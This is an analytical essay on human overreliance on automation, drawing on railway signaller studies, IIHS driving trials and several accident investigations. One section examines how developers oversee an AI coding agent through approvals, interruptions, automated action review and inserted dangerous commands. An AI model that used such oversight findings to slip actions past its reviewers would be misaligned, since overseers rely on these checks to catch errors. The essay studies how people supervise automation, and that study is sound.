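In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) used a questionnaire and workplace observation to study UK railway signallers who supervise Automatic Route Setting. This system sets each train's path from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. A signaller who disagrees can set a route before the system does, or switch the system off for a section of track. The system doesn't display the route it is about to set, so signallers have to predict it from experience.

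A researcher sat with 21 signallers in four signalling centres for 24 sessions of 90 minutes each and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. All the signallers had used the system for at least five years. On average, they spent 48 percent of the time just monitoring, 9 percent intervening and 22 percent on things unrelated to signalling. Individuals' monitoring time ranged from 16 to 73 percent, and signallers at the same workstation differed even though they had nearly the same traffic.

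The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. The eight were more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, and they trusted it more. They did not rate it as more competent, although in laboratory studies competence is usually the best predictor of trust.

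One possible reason is that the signallers already agreed about the system's competence. They all thought it performed well in normal running, and they strongly doubted it coped with disruption. This is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend, and the signallers may have developed it over years of seeing the system in both conditions.

The link between understanding and trust is plausible but uncertain. The researchers compared 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour, which takes 57 tests. They found nine significant results, where chance alone would produce about three. The signallers also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. The cause could run the other way, if people who often step in see more of the system's odd decisions and conclude that they don't understand it.

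The results on monitoring matter more for overreliance than those on intervention. None of the trust ratings differed between signallers who monitored most and those who monitored least, although the theory of falling checks predicts that people who trust a system more will watch it less. Signallers who spent more time on other things were more likely to believe that the system was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. This may be a sign of complacency, but they may also have known when it was safe to look away. Signallers generally sat up and watched closely around the times they intervened and leaned back when little was happening, and none of them left the desk for as long as three minutes. Balfe and colleagues counted conversations with the researcher as time away from signalling, so the observer may have caused some of the inattention.

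### Four weeks with a car that steers

Drivers on public roads have fewer years of practice than signallers, and nobody assesses their competence with automation. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, published two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which researchers lent people cars fitted with cameras for four weeks. Each car had partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

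*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 drivers of a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system. The table gives the percentage of motorway driving time that drivers spent doing something else with their hands and eyes, such as eating or using a phone.

| | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
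| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were distracted less with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but by the second fortnight they were distracted more. We would expect this pattern if uneventful experience makes drivers less cautious, but the data cover very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for 1.0 hour of the recorded motorway driving and group B for 0.6 hours, so group B's figure of 24.7 percent represents about nine minutes of distraction. The increase in group A was not statistically significant. Drivers also used the automation less in the second fortnight, and if the cautious ones had stopped using it, the average would have risen without anyone becoming less attentive.

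An earlier IIHS report, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, says drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist. That result came from an analysis of group A, so it does not independently confirm the pattern.

Before the trial, researchers told groups A and B about the limits of the automation, but emphasised its benefits to group C. From the start, group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist. Incomplete training could explain this. If it does, learning about the limits protected groups A and B for only a couple of weeks.

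But drivers were not randomly assigned to their training. The groups took part one after another between 2016 and 2019, and Volvo had updated the software twice by the time group C started. The car now kept steering on stretches where it had previously stopped, and gave more urgent warnings when drivers let go of the wheel. Group C also drove more than twice as many hours on motorways as either of the other groups. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the training, the software and the motorway driving. To test the training, they would have had to randomly assign drivers to one description or the other in identical cars.

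### What the warnings taught drivers

The second IIHS study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. It analysed 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles. Autopilot checks whether the driver is applying a slight turning force to the wheel. If not, it displays a silent message and a flashing blue light. After up to about 15 seconds it adds a sound, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it slows the car and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

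Drivers learned to respond before the sound came on. Between the first week and the fourth, warnings that ended at the silent stage rose by 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, which at 60 miles an hour is one every three minutes. Warnings that went further fell by 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

Around the silent warnings, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended. IIHS president David Harkey says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers will nudge the wheel if they are trained to think that this is what paying attention means.

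In just over half of the silent warnings where the cameras showed the driver's hands, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to register. Some drivers used a knee to activate the sensor. The warning also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. They looked at the road 77 percent of the time before a silent warning, but only 56 percent during it.

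Mueller and colleagues view the later stages more favourably because long lapses became rarer. Drivers experienced nine lockouts in the first week and one in the fourth. This is a benefit if one half-minute lapse is more dangerous than several short ones. However, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall is weak evidence about drivers in general.

A warning system that tracked the driver's eyes would be harder to satisfy without looking up. But like the reminders on the Swedish test track, it would give drivers no information about the car's mistakes.

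These figures also cover only the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after each warning. The researchers did not measure attention over whole trips, and for about a third of the silent warnings they had no usable record of where drivers were looking.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Software developers now supervise AI agents that write and run code. A developer can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent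 for new users.

On one reading, people oversee the agent less as they get used to it and stop examining each action, as an operator might stop checking a reliable aid's diagnoses. The news site The Decoder leaned toward this reading in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

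Experienced users may instead oversee the agent differently, by watching it work and stepping in when needed. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rose together. But the rise in interruptions may come partly from automatic approval itself, because users who no longer approve each action can't refuse a bad one and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often.

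To choose between these readings, we would need to know how often the agent made mistakes. If it goes wrong in ten of every 100 turns, nine well-aimed interruptions would catch almost all of its errors. If it goes wrong in 30, users would miss at least 21. The other field studies have the same gap. Balfe and colleagues did not count the wrong routes that signallers overlooked. The IIHS researchers could record how often drivers looked away, but they did not count the hazards that the cars failed to handle.

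At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have switched to automatic approval because they disliked the prompts, whatever they thought of the agent. From 14 August, Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Since then, a user on those plans who approves nothing by hand may never have changed the settings.

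Anthropic has an interest in how safe its product looks, and it controls the records. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But no outside group appears to have published independent logs of approvals and interruptions in 2026.

Other researchers have relied on developers' own accounts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason, which 65 percent gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. This supports the second reading, but developers can report only the errors they noticed. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who check an agent's work repeatedly until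 they are satisfied. One starts by counting how many tests the code passes. This is a sensible first step, but it would miss any error the tests don't cover.

Anthropic's August article comes closest to recording missed cues. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests to act, which the company considers a sign of habit. The figure alone can't establish that, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent if that share of requests were harmless. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

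A company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of these commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused only about 5 percent. This would fit the theory that people check less after a long run without visible errors. The testers may also have been tired, or those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

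The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In Anthropic's version, the dangerous command never ran, so testers who approved it saw no harm. A repeat could also test the effect of feedback by telling a second group about the mistake immediately, then showing them another dangerous command later in the session.

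## Accident investigations

After a serious accident, investigators establish what each person involved had seen and known. Nobody did this for the testers who approved a dangerous command, because they came to no harm.

### A ship that followed its map

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket Island at 22:25 the next day, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers thought the ship was about 17 nautical miles east of its actual position.

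The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About an hour after departure, the GPS receiver's antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. Wind and sea then pushed the ship west-southwest at about half a mile an hour for some 33 hours (Lee and See give 24).

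The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps. It then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR", much smaller than its normal readings, on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The map on the console looked the same as before, with the ship on its planned track. The receiver could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

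The officers had reason to expect a more obvious warning. Earlier interruptions of the GPS signal had made the map jump about and had usually set off a console alarm, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed data, the two positions agreed, so the alarm did not sound. The NTSB concluded that the officers had been relying on this alarm instead of checking the receiver's status. They had also seen the small letters many times during brief interruptions and may have learned to ignore them.

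Every hour the officers plotted the ship's position by hand, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot always agreed with the map. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, which at a steady rate would have reached about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

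The officers also had cues from outside the ship in the last few hours. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but didn't confirm it by eye because of glare. The target was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away. After the second officer took over at 20:00, lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He told the captain he had seen the next buoy, although he hadn't, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it.

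His explanation is unusually direct evidence of overreliance, because he knew that an expected buoy was missing and still trusted the automated position. He was more like the life-support student who saw that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed the diagnosis anyway than like the students who never looked at the readings.

The second officer had joined the ship in May and received three weeks of on-the-job training. He learned by reading manuals, watching others and operating the system in routine conditions, so the NTSB thought he probably had very little experience with malfunctions. The manufacturer sold classroom and simulator training, but the cruise line had not bought it. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first, followed by their inadequate training, the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's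 failure to act on several cues.

The case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of mediocre feedback. The best evidence for that effect comes from the ship's earlier voyages. Officers noticed when an interruption set off the loud alarm and switched the autopilot to another mode, but when the signal failed without that alarm, nobody noticed for a day and a half. This is good evidence that officers respond to a clear warning, but it doesn't show that clearer warnings would have made them trust the GPS less between alarms.

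### An exception that training left out

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214 approached San Francisco too high in clear weather. The pilot at the controls was still completing his training on the Boeing 777. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how he tried to descend faster by selecting an autopilot mode that instead started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the selected speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The aircraft slowed, sank below the correct path and hit a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died.

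The pilots had several cues. A display in front of each pilot showed the word HOLD in green. The speed indicator showed the aircraft slowing, and lights beside the runway turned red as the aircraft sank too low. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the case, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots. The crew had selected 137 knots, and no pilot advanced the throttles until 28 seconds after the speed dropped below that.

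The pilots told investigators that they thought the autothrottle should have engaged by itself. It has a "wakeup" feature that restores the selected speed when the aircraft gets too slow, but the feature doesn't work in HOLD mode. The airline's training slides did not mention this exception, and its simulator training demonstrated the feature without showing a case in which it stays off. Boeing's manual was also unclear about the exception, and many of the 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know about it.

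The Berlin experiments did not test this form of partial training. The pilots had learned about a wakeup feature that they could rely on in many circumstances, but their training left out the situation in which they could not.

However, an instructor at the airline had run into the exception several times and told his students about it, including the pilot who flew the accident approach. As far as the account shows, that pilot had never seen it demonstrated. Perhaps he forgot it, as the new users of cruise control forgot limitations they never encountered. He would also have needed to notice that he was in HOLD, and knowing about the exception might not have been enough for that.

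His training had another gap. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this was his first visual approach in a real 777 without a glideslope, a radio signal that guides the descent, and he felt stressed about it. The airline wanted pilots to use as much automation as possible. They usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet, according to *Operational Factors*, the NTSB's slides from the investigation. The crew therefore had little practice in the manual flying this approach required.

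The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to the crew's expectations, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The probable cause it gave was the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of speed control, the poor monitoring and the late decision to abandon the landing, and it did not name overreliance there. It listed the inadequate description of the autothrottle in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as a contributing factor. Board member Robert Sumwalt put more weight on the pilot's expectations. He told AOPA, a US pilots' association, that the pilot expected the aircraft to do something it wasn't designed to do, and that the pilot's training "may have misled him".

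In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the US aviation regulator for a demonstration of the circumstances in which the autothrottle gives no protection against low speed. The accident had revealed what was missing from the training course but not how best to teach it, so the board also asked for an expert panel to identify the most effective ways to train crews on automated flight systems.

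### Trained to trust a missile system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department, published a short summary of its investigation and classified the full report. The Patriot system had identified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

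The operators were supposed to get a cue from a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft send when a battery queries them, but this identification system performed very poorly. The board found that people had seen the same problem in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also got little information from other radars and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The summary calls the displays, software and operating procedures a poor match for the conditions but does not describe what was on the screen before either shot.

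According to the board, the procedures were largely automatic and "operators were trained to trust the system's software". That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when people have little time to question each target. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very accurate system will produce some false targets. If the batteries observed friendly aircraft two million times and misidentified one in a million, they would mistake two aircraft for missiles. Both numbers are invented, but the board did estimate that possible observations ran into the millions. With nine real missiles, two of the eleven targets identified as missiles, or nearly one in five, would be friendly aircraft. An operator told that the software is right 999,999 times in a million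 would not know that its missile warnings were wrong far more often.

The case fits both causal claims. Training encouraged operators to trust the system without preparing them for airspace full of friendly aircraft, and poor identification left them without a clear sign of error. But the board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The summary also omits whether the operators had any doubts and how many seconds they had to act on them, so it is unclear whether more sceptical operators could have saved the aircraft.

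### An operator whom nobody supervised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to step in if necessary. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

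The available cue was the sight of the woman, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her. The company had told its operators to watch the road and banned them from using phones, so gaps in training do not explain the lapse well. But some months earlier it had stopped putting a second person in the car, and it rarely reviewed the footage from the camera that recorded each operator.

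The operator therefore lacked feedback on her own behaviour as well as on the car's. The theory of learned carelessness predicts that people will look at their phones more if doing so usually leads to no accident and no comment from a supervisor. A supervisor could have broken that pattern by reviewing a few minutes of video each week, without teaching operators anything new about the software.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed the company's ineffective oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors, and attributed both to a poor safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for criminally charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

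### When nothing is broken

Cox observes that discussions of overreliance usually concern automation that fails, whereas the automation on the Asiana flight "worked exactly as designed". The pilots expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed, so when it did not, they experienced a first failure even though the autothrottle had not malfunctioned.

In two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, partially automated Ford cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people in total. US regulators reported in 2025 that the system is designed not to respond to some distant stationary objects at motorway speeds, so that it doesn't brake for false alarms. Drivers must watch for those objects themselves, and a driver who doesn't know about this limit will mistake it for a sudden failure.

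These facts alone aren't enough to attribute the two crashes to overreliance. We would need to know what each driver saw, expected and had learned about the system. Police also charged the Philadelphia driver with driving under the influence, and impairment could instead explain why that driver didn't react.

It seems best to count as a failure any case in which the machine doesn't do something the operator could reasonably expect of it. The autothrottle case qualifies because the training had demonstrated the wakeup feature but not its exception. Cruise control that doesn't stop at a red light hasn't failed in this sense if the manual and the dealer both told the driver that it wouldn't. But what an operator can reasonably expect depends on the training, so the same behavior could be a failure for one operator and not for another, a difference that a manufacturer's reliability figure can't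 reflect.

The Royal Majesty accident shows another way real failures are harder to define than laboratory ones. The loose cable was the only broken part. The GPS receiver marked its positions as invalid, as its maker intended. The autopilot came from another company, whose designers expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank positions and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. Both devices worked as designed, and the error arose from the mismatch between them.

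In most laboratory tasks, one aid fails while everything else stays correct, so participants can find the error by checking the other gauges or readings. On the Royal Majesty, the map, the hourly plot and the console alarm all depended on the same bad data. An officer who checked them every five minutes would have scored well on a measure that counts checks, but he would have found nothing wrong. He needed an independent source, such as Loran-C, the depth sounder or the view from the window.

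This makes it harder to apply the laboratory findings on training. A trainer can list an aid's functions and stage a failure of each one, but might never think of a failure that arises only when two devices are connected. The NTSB recommended that engineers work through the consequences of each possible fault, and repeat this once all the equipment on a ship is final. Trainers could use such an analysis to choose which failures to include, and in this case it might have led someone to fix the fault first.

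### Complacency as a cause or a label

Some researchers think that investigators should not use "complacency" as an explanation. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that it replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into something more specific and measurable. If an investigator says the officers missed the small letters because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the letters, the explanation is circular. It also can't be proved wrong, since any missed cue will confirm it.

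They also objected that the label shifts attention to the operator's character. Once a report has blamed complacency, its readers may see less need to ask why the display was in another room. Hindsight also makes it easier to blame the operator. Blue and white water ahead is an obvious warning to anyone who knows the ship is about to run aground, but the second officer had a map showing deep water.

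In a 2008 reply, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on) as scientific concepts. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physical signs and ratings, and can distinguish them from how well a person performs. Theories that use these concepts also make predictions that could turn out to be false.

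The reply is convincing for experiments that measure checking before anything goes wrong, as Bahner and colleagues did. This measure is still open to Moray and Inagaki's objection, but it is separate from the outcome it is meant to explain.

Accident reports differ in how much evidence of complacency they provide beyond the accident itself. The second officer of the Royal Majesty testified that he did not normally use Loran-C to verify the GPS, which is evidence of a habit independent of the grounding. The published findings on the Asiana crew contain no similar evidence of how often they looked at their speed on earlier flights. Calling them complacent based on one bad approach would be the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel describe.

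The worry about blaming operators is reasonable, but it doesn't require abandoning the idea of overreliance. The Asiana pilots had followed their airline's policy of maximum automation, and the Patriot operators had learned to trust their software. Both groups could rely on a machine too much while doing what their employers wanted. In its report on the Royal Majesty, the NTSB names overreliance outright but also criticises two manufacturers, the cruise line and international standards. Prosecutors in Tempe secured a conviction only against the operator, and the dispute over the term "overreliance" had little to do with that.

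### How much one accident can prove

An accident report can show that trained people doing their ordinary work sometimes rely on a machine when it is wrong and miss cues that would have revealed the error. Unlike most participants in the experiments, the officers of the Royal Majesty had years of experience at sea and were responsible for the lives of 1,500 people.

Accident reports can't show how often overreliance leads operators to miss cues, because they leave out safe voyages. If 90 of 100 wrecked ships had crews who never cross-checked their position, but so did 90 of 100 ships that arrived safely, the comparison would give no evidence that failing to cross-check raised the risk of a wreck. Studying more accidents doesn't solve this problem. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. Without comparable data on safe voyages,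 that figure can't show how much inadequate knowledge raises the risk of an accident.

Investigators also have to judge what would have happened under different conditions, and some of these judgements are much more certain than others. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* quotes Cox as saying that if low-speed protection had worked in HOLD, the autothrottle would probably have responded 20 seconds before impact, which "may have prevented the accident". Engineers can estimate how an aircraft would respond to more thrust, but they have no comparable way to calculate whether a tired pilot who had once practised the exception would have noticed a green word on a display.

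Whether a better alarm would have prevented an accident depends on how the operator would have responded. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm had been left at its harbour setting of zero. The NTSB found that at its usual setting it could have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding, and thought that he could then have corrected the course. He probably would have, since a loud alarm is harder to dismiss than a missing buoy. But the lookouts had warned him several times that evening, and he had trusted the map each time.
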